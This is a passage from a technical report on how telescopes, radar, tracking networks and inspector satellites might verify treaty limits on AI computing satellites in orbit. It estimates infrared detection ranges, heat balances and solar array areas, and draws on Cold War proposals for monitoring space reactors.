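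In May 1988 the Federation of American Scientists and a committee of Soviet scientists jointly proposed banning nuclear reactors in Earth orbit, whatever their purpose. Primack, Abrams and colleagues (1989) argued in *Space Reactor Arms Control* that weapons in orbit would probably need reactors whenever they were on alert, so banning reactors would restrain the weapons, and that reactors would be easier to check for than the weapons themselves. The proposal allowed reactors on deep-space missions and a few tests in orbit for those missions. The US and Soviet governments never adopted it.

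The scientists expected verification to rely mainly on heat, since SP-100's radiators would have glowed deep red at their design temperature of 800 K. A reactor that a state launched but never switched on would be much harder to detect, so Primack and colleagues suggested inspecting payloads before launch. They also argued that no government would spend billions launching high-powered reactors without first testing them in space, where others could detect the tests.

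The argument about testing is weaker for computers. Engineers can run chips at full power on the ground, and a few satellites operating openly would be enough to show that a dormant fleet's radiators and pumps work.

### How far away a telescope could detect the heat

Hafemeister (1989), in *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, calculated whether existing telescopes could detect violations of such a ban. The capabilities of military sensors were secret, so Hafemeister used unclassified figures for the Air Force Maui Optical Station (AMOS), which had telescopes 1.2 and 1.6 metres across at an altitude of 3,000 metres in Hawaii. If the secret sensors were better, the results would be a lower limit on what the United States could detect.

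The air blocks most infrared light but is fairly clear in two bands, at wavelengths of 3 to 4 and 8 to 13 micrometres. The sky also glows in the infrared, so a small rocking mirror points the telescope's view alternately at the satellite and at the empty sky beside it, and a computer subtracts the sky reading from the satellite reading. In a one-second measurement, AMOS could just detect a signal equal to the noise, which was 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square centimetre in the shorter band and 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the longer one.

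The closest match to a computing satellite among Hafemeister's sources is the dynamic isotope power system, a planned small generator powered by the heat of decaying plutonium. It would have produced 6 kW of electricity and shed 19 kW of heat from radiators at 330 K. About 35 per cent of that heat falls between 8 and 13 micrometres. Spread over a sphere with a radius of 300 km, this share comes to 5.9 × 10⁻¹³ watts per square centimetre, almost 120,000 times the AMOS limit. Because brightness falls with the square of distance, the telescope could be about 340 times farther away, or roughly 100,000 km, before the signal fell to the noise level.

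| Source | Heat shed | Radiator temperature | Range, 8–13 micrometres | Range, 3–4 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-100 reactor | 2,400 kW | 800 K | 800,000 km | 600,000 km |
| SP-100, 20 hours after shutdown | 27 kW | 270 K | 100,000 km | 6,400 km |
| Dynamic isotope system | 19 kW | 330 K | 100,000 km | 12,000 km |
| Smaller isotope generator | 4.1 kW | 500 K | 40,000 km | 16,000 km |
| Sphere with 1 square metre of surface | 0.3 kW | 270 K | 10,000 km | 700 km |

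For a given temperature, the detection range grows with the square root of the power. A computing satellite shedding 100 kW at 330 K gives off 5.3 times as much heat as the isotope system, so AMOS could have registered it at 2.3 times the distance, about 230,000 km. A careful analyst would want a signal at least five times the noise, which reduces the range to about 100,000 km. The satellites that SpaceX plans would fly no higher than about 2,000 km, well within that range.

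Hafemeister treated the radiator as a sphere that radiates equally in all directions. A flat panel is twice as bright as this sphere when seen face-on and nearly invisible when seen edge-on, so the detection range depends on where the observer is. Cloud completely blocks a ground telescope's view.

*On the Impact of Satellite Constellations on Astronomical Observations with ESO telescopes* (2020), a study for the European Southern Observatory, estimates that an ordinary satellite at about 300 K and an altitude of 2,000 km has a brightness of up to 100 janskys in a band around 10 micrometres. The upper value is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per square centimetre in Hafemeister's units, nearly 300 times the AMOS limit. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021) concludes that VISIR, an infrared instrument on a large telescope in Chile, would easily detect such a satellite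 in one exposure of a small fraction of a second.

### Why the isotope source got only medium confidence

Every satellite emits infrared radiation, so detecting it does little to identify the source. Hafemeister was very confident of identifying SP-100 beyond geosynchronous orbit, which is about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. He had only medium confidence of identifying the isotope systems, and only in low orbit under favourable conditions.

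The difference comes from temperature. A body at 800 K is brightest near 3.6 micrometres, while an ordinary satellite near 300 K is brightest near 10 micrometres. An analyst can therefore use the ratio of brightness at 4 micrometres to brightness at 10 micrometres. By Hafemeister's calculation, this ratio is 0.072 for a black body at 300 K and 5.5 at 800 K, a factor of 77. The same formula gives 0.14 for a radiator at 330 K, only twice the value at 300 K. Even that difference shrinks when the radiator's light mixes with light from the rest of the satellite.

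To identify the isotope source, an analyst would have to estimate the heat from the rest of the satellite and subtract it. Hafemeister assumed that the rest was at 270 K and radiated about 0.3 kW per square metre. On a small satellite with 20 square metres of surface, the isotope system would give off 3.2 times as much heat as everything else. On one with 100 square metres, the ratio would be only 0.6, and a modest error about the satellite's size or materials could hide an isotope source or make one appear to be present when it wasn't.

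A thermal camera passing nearby could distinguish the radiator from the satellite's body, and Hafemeister rated this method highly for the isotope generator at 500 K. It would work less well on a panel at 330 K, which would stand out less from its surroundings. The owner could also turn the radiator away or cover it during a brief encounter.

### Pointing the heat away

An owner who knew where the telescopes were could try to direct the heat away from them. Hafemeister discussed a proposal by General Atomics, an American reactor builder, for a "radiator in a waste basket". A thermal barrier would surround the reactor and let heat out only through an opening on one side. For a reactor producing 6 kW of electricity, the beam would be a cone about 90 degrees wide. It would cover roughly 15 per cent of all directions, so most observers would be outside it.

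Hafemeister had four replies. Satellites in higher orbits would sometimes pass through the beam and detect it. The restricted opening would make the radiator less efficient, so the satellite's cross-section would have to be about ten times larger, which an ordinary visible-light telescope could detect. A reactor's gamma rays would still escape in all directions. And a suspicious state could send up a rocket or the space shuttle for a closer look.

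The reply about gamma rays does not apply to solar-powered chips, but the reply about size is stronger for a computing satellite because its radiator is already large. Enlarging an 83-square-metre panel tenfold would give 830 square metres, more than AI1's entire solar array. Higher orbits also hold far more satellites now than in 1989, though few of them carry suitable infrared sensors.

Radiator panels stay coolest when they are edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth, so a designer may hide them from the ground without meaning to. A telescope directly below the satellite would see almost none of their surface. It would see more when the satellite was low in the sky, but another satellite ahead or behind in a similar orbit would have the best view.

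### The heat balance of a solar-powered satellite

Over any period longer than it takes to warm up, a solar-powered satellite emits as much energy as it absorbs, whether or not its chips are running. This difficulty did not arise for reactors. Except for a little radio and laser light, all the energy leaves as heat. When the chips are working, the array turns some of the absorbed sunlight into electricity, and the radiators shed that energy as heat. When the chips are idle, the same energy stays in the array and warms it.

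This report's own estimate of the size of this effect comes from a simple calculation. It assumes a flat array of 294 square metres facing the Sun, in sunlight of 1,361 watts per square metre. The array absorbs 90 per cent of the light, converts 25 per cent of the light into electricity when there is demand, and radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.85. All the electricity goes to the chips. The calculation ignores heat from the Earth, the satellite's body and any battery, and treats idle radiators as completely cold.

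Each square metre of the array absorbs 1,225 watts. When the chips are idle, the array must radiate all of this, and its temperature reaches 336 K. When they are working, 340 watts leave as electricity and the array radiates the remaining 885, which keeps it at 310 K.

| | Chips idle | Chips working |
|---|---|---|
| Array temperature | 336 K | 310 K |
| Heat from the array | 360 kW | 260 kW |
| Heat from the radiators | about 0 kW | 100 kW |
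| Total heat | 360 kW | 360 kW |
| Part of it at 8–13 micrometres | 123 kW | 119 kW |
| Part of it at 3–4 micrometres | 1.9 kW | 1.2 kW |

So an idle array is hotter than the radiators of a working computer. In the 8–13 micrometre band, where AMOS had its longest ranges, switching on 100 kW of chips would dim the satellite by about 3 per cent. The radiators would emit 0.38 times as much as the array, a worse ratio than Hafemeister found for the isotope source on a large satellite. Scaling the source up to 100 kW therefore makes a computing satellite much easier to detect but no easier to identify.

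The temperatures depend on the array's efficiency but not on its area. Quartz reports 250 watts per square metre for AI1, which corresponds to an efficiency of about 18 per cent. An array with that efficiency would cool only to about 317 K at full power.

The 3–4 micrometre band looks more promising because the satellite's heat there falls by almost 40 per cent when the chips start, but reflected sunlight mixes with that heat. Lee, Seitzer and colleagues note in *Distinguishing Active Box-Wing and Cylindrical Geostationary Satellites using IR Photometry* (2017) that measurements at 3.4 micrometres mostly record reflected sunlight. A small change in a panel's angle could therefore affect the measurement more than starting the chips does.

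In *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects*, Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in general terms. They expect solar panels to run cooler when a satellite is busy and warmer when it is idle, and they list on-board data processing among the activities that would cool the panels. Battery charging, radio transmission and electric thrusters would also cool them.

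### Separating the array from the radiators

The totals obscure the computing because they add the array and the radiators together. But the array faces the Sun and the radiators stand edge-on to it, so from some directions at right angles to the sunlight, an observer would see the radiators broadside and almost none of the array. From there, switching on the chips would turn a cold panel into one at 330 K, a far larger change than 3 per cent. Lee and colleagues used observations from roughly this angle, which mostly recorded the body for satellites with a box-shaped body and two wings of solar panels.

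Observers can also look for a satellite's waste heat while it is in the Earth's shadow. At an altitude of 600 km, a satellite whose orbital plane is aligned with the Sun spends about 35 minutes of every 97-minute orbit in darkness. The thin solar array cools within minutes, but the radiators stay warm if the chips keep running on batteries. The satellite then gives off more heat than it absorbs, and nearly all of the excess comes from its electrical equipment. Running a 100 kW load through the shadow would take about 60 kWh of storage. A satellite without such batteries would have to stop computing, which an infrared telescope could also detect. Satellites in sun-synchronous orbits along the line between day and night would offer few of these opportunities because they stay in sunlight for all or most of the year.

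The design by Gaalema and colleagues instead puts the chips directly behind the solar cells. Each panel has cells on the front, an insulating gap, and a radiator on the back that sheds the chips' heat, so the satellite would have no separate radiators for an analyst to find. Under nearly ideal assumptions at 1,000 km, the cells would run at about 87°C and the radiator at 22°C.

However, an observer on the shaded side might easily be able to tell when the satellite is idle. If the cells stopped delivering power, all the absorbed heat would have to leave from the front. By the same kind of balance as before, the front would climb to nearly 120°C, and the back would fall far below freezing unless heat leaked through the gap. The practical version of the design, with cheaper cells at about 70°C and a back at about 35°C, lets some heat leak through and would show a smaller change.

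This ambiguity does not arise with a reactor-powered satellite. At SP-100's efficiency of 4 per cent, a reactor would have to produce about 2,500 kW of heat to supply 100 kW of electricity, and the satellite would emit all of that heat in addition to what it absorbed from the Sun. If its total emission exceeded the most sunlight its surfaces could absorb, an analyst could conclude that it had another source of energy.

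*Infrared Sensing for Space-Based Space Domain Awareness* (Wright, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of such an excess. It models an object 1 metre across, first warmed only by sunlight and then with an additional 1 kW from inside. The extra power raises the object's temperature by about 50 K and its brightness between 5 and 6.4 micrometres almost fourfold. The result holds if the power comes from a reactor, an isotope source or a charged battery. It does not apply to a computer running directly on solar panels, because the electricity is part of the sunlight that the model has already counted.

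A reactor also emits gamma rays and positrons, which chips cannot produce. In *Detection of Space Reactors by their Gamma-ray and Positron Emissions*, Primack, Pinto and Prilutsky (1989) calculated that COMPTEL, a gamma-ray telescope then awaiting launch, could detect the SP-100 reactor at 8,000 km, or at 650 km if shielding surrounded it. An American satellite built to study the Sun had already detected gamma rays and positrons from almost every Soviet radar satellite operating since 1980. These emissions would confirm that a hot object was a reactor, but a solar-powered computer has no comparable emission that would identify it.

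### Temperatures measured from orbit

Hafemeister calculated ranges for equipment that mostly never flew. More recent work has used real satellites. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a space telescope in low orbit, began mapping the sky in 2010 at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres. It was built for astronomy, but satellites left streaks across many of its images. A streak shows no detail, but an analyst can estimate the satellite's temperature by comparing the streak's brightness in the four bands.

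Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues (2025), in *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, searched the WISE archive for satellites and rocket bodies in geosynchronous orbit and matched more than 300 of them to known objects. For one communications satellite, which they call ThermalSat A, the operator supplied readings from onboard thermometers. As the side facing WISE turned away from the Sun, it cooled until a heater came on. WISE happened to photograph the satellite at about that time, and the temperature derived from the image matched the thermometer reading within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that the heater was on and that the satellite therefore had power.

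This is good evidence that the method works, but it is one measurement of one satellite. To protect the operator, the researchers rescaled the published temperatures to run from 0 to 1, so readers cannot convert the margin of error to degrees. The measurement also gave a single temperature for the whole satellite, so it would not distinguish an array at 310 K from radiators at 330 K.

Caddy and colleagues therefore calculated what a telescope would need to distinguish hot parts from cold ones. They assumed an instrument about the size of WISE, but with eight filters between 3 and 20 micrometres. To recognise a difference of about 100°C, such as a thruster firing might cause, it would need a signal ten times the noise, which could take as little as 10 seconds of observation. A difference of about 10°C, which they associate with changes in the flow of power, would require a signal more than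 1,000 times the noise and about five minutes of observation. The 20-degree gap between array and radiators in the estimate above is much closer to the 10°C case.

These times are for satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km from the telescope. The telescope would receive about 1,300 times as much light from the same satellite at 1,000 km. If the random arrival of light is the main source of noise, as Catsamas and colleagues assume in their model, the five-minute exposure would shrink to about a quarter of a second at that distance and about one second at 2,000 km. A telescope in orbit could collect enough light from a computing satellite during a single pass.

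An orbiting telescope would have to follow the satellite while observing it. Two satellites in low orbit can pass each other at up to 15 km per second. At that speed and a distance of 1,000 km, the telescope would have to turn almost one degree per second. WISE did not follow satellites during its exposures of about eight seconds. The viewing angle also changes throughout the pass, which changes the relative areas of solar array and radiator visible to the telescope.

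Calibration is harder than collecting enough light. A signal 1,000 times the noise is useful only if the analyst knows each filter's sensitivity to about 0.1 per cent. The errors in WISE's two longest bands were so large that Caddy and colleagues did not try to find two temperatures in its data. Earlier observers used a 3.6-metre telescope on Maui to measure the brightness of ten geosynchronous satellites, but their errors of 4 to 10 per cent were too large to detect the 3 per cent dimming estimated above.

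Catsamas and colleagues review other attempts to classify satellites by their heat, which have had mixed results. Observers on Maui found that a retired satellite was cooler than it had been when active. Temperature measurements from the Midcourse Space Experiment, an American satellite built partly for space surveillance, could not distinguish working satellites from spent rocket bodies.

Lee and colleagues had more success distinguishing satellites by shape. Using over 860 WISE observations, they compared 245 satellites with a box-shaped body and solar wings to 18 cylindrical ones. The two groups differed in the ratio of their brightness at 4.6 and 12 micrometres. Other researchers later found that the same kind of comparison could not separate satellites of similar shape.

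Lee and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such data. An unidentified satellite whose infrared colours are far from those of known satellites is probably built differently and worth examining more closely. A computing satellite with unusually large radiators might stand out in this way, though its colours would no longer be unusual if satellites like AI1 became common.

### A chip and a heater

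An observer with a good broadside view of the radiators can measure their temperature. If their area is also known, for example from close inspection by another satellite, the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power they radiate. An error of 10 K at 330 K changes the result by about 12 per cent, which is small enough for checking a treaty limit on power. The area of the solar array sets a separate upper limit on the power the satellite can sustain.

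Even so, this measures heat, not computing. WISE detected a heater on ThermalSat A, and 100 kW of chips would warm a radiator exactly as 100 kW of heating wire would. An owner could therefore run heaters while the chips were idle to disguise when a cluster was in use, or put heaters in a satellite without chips to exaggerate the size of a fleet. It is harder to make computing look smaller than it is, because chips running at 100 kW must shed 100 kW of heat.

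The measurement could sometimes rule out the possibility that the object is a powerful radar or communications satellite. Such a satellite transmits a good part of its electricity as radio waves, so its radiators shed noticeably less power than its solar array supplies, while a computing satellite's radiators shed nearly all of it. If a transmitter turned half its power into radio waves, a measurement error of 12 per cent would not hide the difference.

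## Tracking, measuring and identifying satellites

Space surveillance uses radars and telescopes to find, track and characterise objects in orbit. It provides the positions needed to point an infrared telescope at a satellite. Some of the same instruments can measure a satellite's solar array, whose area limits the power available for chips.

### From launch to catalogue entry

The launch of a large satellite is hard to hide because the rocket burns for several minutes, and infrared satellites can detect its exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away. The United States operates such satellites to warn of missile attacks, but they also detect space launches. Their data show the time, place and heading of a launch, from which analysts can estimate the plane of the new orbit.

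Next, as the new object passes overhead, a radar measures its direction, its distance and how fast that distance is changing. The pass lasts only a few minutes, but a computer can fit a rough orbit to the data. Six numbers describe the orbit's size, shape and orientation and the satellite's position along it. The computer uses them to predict when the object will pass the next radar, and measurements from each further pass reduce the errors.

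The errors grow again when nobody is observing the satellite. If the estimate of the orbit's radius is wrong by 10 metres, the satellite will be 94 metres ahead of or behind its predicted position after one orbit, and about 1.4 km after a day. Air drag and the satellite's own thrusters make the prediction worse. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) cites 148,696 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in six months of 2025 by Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. That is about 36 a year for each satellite, so a catalogue must be updated constantly.

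Manoeuvring would not hide a satellite for long. Turning the plane of a low orbit by one degree takes a velocity change of about 130 metres per second, which uses a lot of propellant, so a satellite missing from its predicted position will usually be elsewhere in nearly the same plane.

Analysts also have to match each object to a launch and an owner. This is harder now that one rocket may carry dozens of payloads. The European Space Agency's annual *Space Environment Report* (ESA, 2026) notes the growth in shared launches, and adds that networks track a great deal of debris, some of it from unknown events. A computing satellite would stand out from the other payloads once it unfolded its panels.

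According to ESA's space debris statistics (2026), the networks were regularly tracking about 47,360 catalogued objects on 2 November 2026, and about 15,800 satellites were working. ESA estimates from a model that there are 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm, so at least 21,000 of them are missing from the catalogue.

Objects in low orbit have traditionally had to be at least 10 cm across to be tracked reliably. The Space Fence, an American radar in the Marshall Islands that began operating in 2020, can detect objects as small as a marble. It cannot follow them continuously, however, because it is a single site (Secure World Foundation, *Space Situational Awareness*, 2024). These limits matter little for a computing satellite, since a solar array of 294 square metres has about 37,000 times the cross-sectional area of a ball 10 cm across.

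Satellites in higher orbits are harder to track by radar because the power needed rises with the fourth power of distance. A radar needs about 1.7 million times as much power to track an object at 36,000 km as at 1,000 km. Tracking networks therefore use telescopes for high orbits, where satellites also move more slowly across the sky.

### Who has the networks

The United States has the largest network and the most complete catalogue. Many of its radars, like many of Russia's and China's, were built for missile warning, and tracking satellites is their secondary role. The table combines the Secure World Foundation's survey with details from the Netherlands Space Office's *SSA for Verification* (2025), a feasibility study for the Dutch foreign ministry.

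| Operator | Main sensors | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Missile-warning radars, Space Fence, telescopes on the ground and in orbit | Historically thin coverage of South America, Africa and Asia |
| Russia | Missile-warning radars, dedicated radars and telescopes | Several sites depend on agreements with former Soviet republics |
| China | Telescopes at seven sites, at least six large military radars | Few sites abroad |
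| European Union | Radars, telescopes and lasers belonging to member states | Radars mostly in Europe, so not yet independent in low orbit |
| Commercial firms working with the US military | About 150 sites worldwide | Access lasts only as long as the contract |

Firms that track satellites include LeoLabs, ExoAnalytic and Slingshot Aerospace. Amateurs also routinely track secret military satellites with small telescopes and binoculars. A state could not stop them from noticing a computing satellite 70 metres wide, even though it could keep the satellite out of its allies' official catalogues.

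Most states have no comparable means. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues conclude that only a small number can meaningfully monitor space for themselves. Silverstein (2023) writes in *Verifying Compliance*, a study of possible limits on anti-satellite weapons, that only the United States had a global system for detecting launches and that no state had a comprehensive picture of activity in orbit. Silverstein also argues that because parties to a treaty distrust one another, they must be able to check compliance without outside help. This would be a serious difficulty for a computing treaty with many members, because most governments would have to buy data or accept the word of a larger power.

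The Netherlands is a fair example of a rich country with modest space-surveillance capabilities. It is exploring whether air-defence radars, four of them on naval ships, could also track satellites. It is also building two telescope stations, one in Europe and one in the Caribbean, which will work only in clear weather at twilight and at night.

### What the Dutch study found

When the Dutch foreign ministry asked whether tracking could verify "responsible behaviour" in orbit, the Netherlands Space Office answered that it could for behaviour that changes where objects are. Tracking networks can establish with reasonable accuracy whether two satellites came within a few hundred metres of each other. They can also detect deliberate collisions, and new debris if the pieces are large enough.

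Tracking cannot detect jamming, hacking or a ground-based laser dazzling a satellite's camera, since none of these alters an orbit. If one satellite damages another with a chemical spray or a burst of microwaves, tracking can show only that the two were close together at the time. The study did not consider computing, but the same reasoning applies, because a satellite follows the same orbit whether it is training an AI model, relaying telephone calls or doing nothing.

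A second obstacle is that governments rarely share what their sensors record. They withhold raw measurements because these would show how good the sensors are, and they leave their own military satellites out of public catalogues. Published orbits often come without error estimates, so outsiders cannot judge claims based on them. The Netherlands Space Office suggests working towards an independent organisation with access to the various databases.

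Operators' own data are often more accurate than radar data, but they depend on the operator's honesty. For satellites like Starmind's, whose positions SpaceX promises to publish, outside tracking would mainly be used to check the published positions.

### From the size of the array to power

The array in the heat-balance estimate above covers 294 square metres and converts 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, supplying 100 kW. At the same efficiency, 1 GW would take 10,000 such satellites, with about 3 square kilometres of array in total.

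The efficiency and constant sunlight are both assumptions. A satellite that spends 35 minutes of every 97-minute orbit in shadow has to charge batteries while it is in sunlight, so it needs an array about 50% larger. The table leaves out battery losses and the power for pumps and other equipment.

| Array and orbit | Area for 100 kW | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 32% efficient, always sunlit | 230 m² | 2.3 km² |
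| 25% efficient, always sunlit | 294 m² | 2.9 km² |
| 18% efficient (as reported for AI1), always sunlit | 400 m² | 4.0 km² |
| 25% efficient, 35 minutes of shadow per orbit | 460 m² | 4.6 km² |

An analyst estimates a satellite's power from the area of its solar array. An array of 294 square metres intercepts 400 kW of sunlight and could deliver from 72 kW with cheap silicon cells to 128 kW with the best cells now in common use in space. The type of cell affects the estimate more than any likely error in measuring the panels, but the area still sets an upper limit on the power the array can deliver.

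Published power figures are a poor substitute for measurement. Quartz reported 150 kW of panels for AI1. In October, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) put the figure above 250 kW. At 250 watts per square metre, the higher figure would raise the estimated panel area from 600 to more than 1,000 square metres.

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) assumes 400 kW per satellite. It scales up from a 105-square-metre reference panel that supplies 25 kW, which implies an array of about 1,680 square metres. The model satellite's radiator has two faces of 110 square metres each. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, it would have to run at about 161°C to shed 400 kW, which is far too hot for chips. This matters little for the study, which is about reflected sunlight, but an analyst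 could apply the same check to a real satellite. If the satellite had those proportions, the analyst could conclude that most of its power was not going into chips.

### How to measure a satellite's panels

A telescope's sharpness depends on the width of its mirror. The 3.6-metre telescope on Maui could in theory separate details 0.2 metres apart on a satellite 740 km away in near-infrared light. Turbulent air would normally blur details less than 3 to 4 metres apart. Adaptive optics removes much of this blur by measuring the distortion and bending a small mirror hundreds of times a second to cancel it.

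At a resolution of 0.2 metres, a satellite 70 metres wide spans 350 resolution elements. If its solar array is a strip 70 metres long and 4.2 metres wide, its area is 294 square metres. An analyst who misplaces each long edge by half an element, or 0.1 metres, gets the area wrong by about 5 per cent. However, the picture shows the strip at an angle, and a panel facing 60 degrees away from the camera appears at half its true area. Solar panels normally face the Sun, whose direction the analyst knows, so correcting for the tilt is usually straightforward. Jangid and colleagues assume that operators point new panels 20 degrees away from the Sun, which would make a correction based on a single picture inaccurate. The analyst could work out the real tilt from several pictures taken at different angles.

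Imaging radar works by day and through cloud. It uses pulses that cover a wide band of frequencies to separate parts of the satellite by their distance from the radar. Detail of 0.2 metres requires a band 750 megahertz wide. For detail across the line of sight, the radar relies on the satellite's apparent rotation as it passes. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a rotation of a little over 4 degrees gives the same 0.2-metre detail. Smooth panels can reflect the pulses away from the radar, so their edges and supports may show up better than their surfaces.

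Brightness over time costs the least to measure but is the least reliable guide to a satellite's area. Jangid and colleagues calculate that a Starmind satellite would typically reach magnitude 6, about the limit of the naked eye under a dark sky. When its panels caught the Sun at the right angle, it would flare to between magnitude 2 and 4, becoming 6 to 40 times as bright with no change in its area. Repeated measurements are more useful for detecting changes, such as when a satellite starts to tumble or unfolds another panel.

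A camera on another satellite can get much closer to its target and has no air to look through. A camera that resolves 0.3 metres on the ground from 600 km resolves 0.05 metres at 100 km, if it can track its target. American inspection satellites already photograph objects in geosynchronous orbit at close range, and commercial firms sell similar pictures of satellites in low orbit.

Inspectors could check a 1 GW fleet of 10,000 satellites by photographing a random sample. Huber gives the chance of catching at least one of *D* violators as about 1 − (1 − κ*f*)^D, where *f* is the fraction of the fleet examined and κ is the probability of recognising a violator when it is examined. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 satellites secretly had oversized arrays. If inspectors photographed a random 500 and had a 90 per cent chance of recognising each oversized array, they would have a 99 per cent chance of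 catching at least one. With only five oversized satellites the chance falls to 21 per cent, but five would add very little computing.

### A computer or a transmitter?

Communications satellites, radar satellites and satellites that beam power to the ground may need solar arrays as large as those of a computing satellite. Several clues could help to distinguish them from computing satellites, but each has exceptions.

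Antennas are probably the best clue to a satellite's purpose. Musk describes a computing satellite as "a lot of solar cells, a radiator, and laser links", without Starlink's complicated antennas (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*). A satellite that transmits tens of kilowatts as radio waves needs a sizeable antenna, which must be out in the open. At the frequency designers most often propose, a power-beaming satellite 600 km up would need an antenna roughly 180 metres across to focus microwaves onto a receiver 1 km wide, and an antenna that size would be easy to see in photographs.

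Large radiators without a large antenna suggest computing. A satellite that beams power by laser is an exception, because it needs only a small telescope and its lasers waste much of their electricity as heat. An owner could also disguise a computing satellite with a dummy antenna, since an unfolding mesh dish weighs little. Observers could not necessarily detect the disguise from the size of the radiators. Transmitters in flat, electronically steered antennas often waste more than half their power, so a real communications satellite may need radiators nearly as large as a computing satellite's.

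Orbit is a weaker clue. Computing satellites need few batteries in orbits with near-permanent sunlight, but radar satellites use the same orbits for the same reason. Communications satellites mostly do not, since their customers need service at all hours. But half of Starmind's fleet is not in sun-synchronous orbits and would regularly pass through the Earth's shadow, so an analyst who looked for computers only in permanent sunlight would miss those satellites.

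Google's Suncatcher design, published in November 2025, would be much easier to recognise. In its example, 81 satellites carrying Google's own AI chips fly at 650 km in a formation 2 km across, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. They stay close because a laser link can carry far more data over a short distance. Hardly any other mission needs dozens of large satellites so close together. The formation would also be evidence that the satellites work as a cluster, which a picture of a single satellite could not show. Routine radar tracking might confuse neighbours at this spacing, but an ordinary telescope would show them as separate points. The absence of such a formation would not rule out computing satellites, because Starmind's would not fly in one.

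A satellite's mass helps analysts estimate its computing capacity more than it helps them identify its purpose. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton, a 100 kW satellite weighs about 1.4 tons. Analysts who know a satellite's area can estimate its mass from how strongly air drag and sunlight pressure disturb its orbit, though frequent thruster firings obscure the effect. They can also add up how much a state's rockets can lift. Turyshev treats mass per kilowatt as one of the quantities that decide whether a computing cluster in orbit is viable, so a builder has strong reasons to keep it low. Total launched mass therefore sets a rough ceiling on a state's computing in orbit, but most of that mass may be something else.

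### Chips aboard a communications constellation

The clues above are based on a satellite built mainly for computing. If an operator instead had 8,000 communications satellites with 25 kW arrays and gave 5 kW on each to AI chips, the fleet would have 40 MW of IT power, as much as 400 of the reference satellites.

The satellites would look almost unchanged from outside. Each would still have its antennas, and it might not need larger solar panels, because a satellite over empty ocean has few customers and power to spare. Its radiators might be slightly larger, but communications satellites already carry processors and amplifiers that give off heat. If the chips were aboard from the first launch, analysts would have no earlier version for comparison.

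Tracking and imaging probably could not distinguish such a fleet from an ordinary one. They could still set an upper limit on the power available for computing, because 8,000 arrays of 25 kW cannot supply more than 200 MW. That limit is five times the power actually used for computing in this example, and a treaty that counted all of it as computing would penalise honest communications companies. Whether the chips could work as one cluster would depend on the links between the satellites.

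### Sending an inspector

In the 1980s the Canadian government studied whether satellites could verify arms control treaties, in a project called PAXSAT. One part, PAXSAT A, dealt with satellites that would inspect other satellites. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues describe the proposal, which Canada never built, as a small constellation whose sensors would determine what a target was for. The approach is plausible because launching mass is expensive, so most of what a satellite carries on its outside is there for a reason.

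An inspector of this kind could gather good evidence about a purpose-built computing satellite by measuring its panels, finding its coolant pipes, counting its laser terminals and taking the temperature of each radiator separately. It could not see the chips inside a satellite, so it would be little better than a ground telescope at detecting chips hidden in a communications satellite.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) proposes using natural radiation to detect a nuclear warhead inside a satellite. Kosmos 2553, a Russian satellite orbiting at about 2,000 km, prompted the idea. American officials suspect it was testing parts for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, while Russia says it belongs to a radar system. The satellite's orbit crosses the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. When these protons strike uranium,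 they knock out many neutrons.

Danagoulian calculates that the uranium in a thermonuclear warhead would release about 91 billion neutrons in six hours. At a distance of 4 km, only about seven an hour would cross a detector 30 cm square. The detector would register roughly one in 240 of those, because it has to reject protons, electrons and the neutrons that rise from the Earth's atmosphere. It would need 7.2 days to collect an average of five counts, which gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one. The instrument would fit in a satellite the size of a small suitcase.

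The calculation assumes that the detector rejects essentially all of the background and that the warhead has no shielding around it. It also applies only to orbits with many fast protons. Scientific American's *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* reports that *Nature* has since published the paper, and quotes the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks the method could work in theory but worries about the political effects of following another state's satellite so closely for a week. There is a precedent for the distance, at least, since a Russian satellite came within 4 km of an American commercial one in 2022 without causing a crisis.

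Chips have no comparable signature. The method works because uranium has a large, heavy nucleus that yields many neutrons, and because there is no ordinary reason to put a hundred kilograms of it on a satellite. Chips are mostly silicon, with copper and small amounts of other metals, and their boards and housings add plastic and aluminium. Protons knock some neutrons out of these materials too, but solar cells, wiring and the satellite's frame contain the same elements. Switching a chip on does not change its nuclei, so the radiation would be the same whether it was computing or idle. Chips also leak faint radio noise, but so do the electronics on every other satellite.

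Huber proposes inspector spacecraft that fire a beam of high-energy X-rays at each satellite and look for neutrons from fission. This would work no better on chips than Danagoulian's method, but the study's orbital simulation is still useful here because an inspector with a camera would have to make the same journeys. Huber simulated visits to 7,852 Starlink satellites and found that 69 inspectors could reach them all in five years, with a typical inspector visiting 141.

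The inspectors save propellant by waiting for their orbital planes to line up with the next target's. The Earth's bulge slowly turns the plane of every orbit at a rate that depends on altitude, so an inspector can move up or down a little and let its plane drift into line. This does not work between sun-synchronous orbits, because their planes all turn at the same rate. Huber needed five inspectors for one group of 61 Starlink satellites spread over six such planes.

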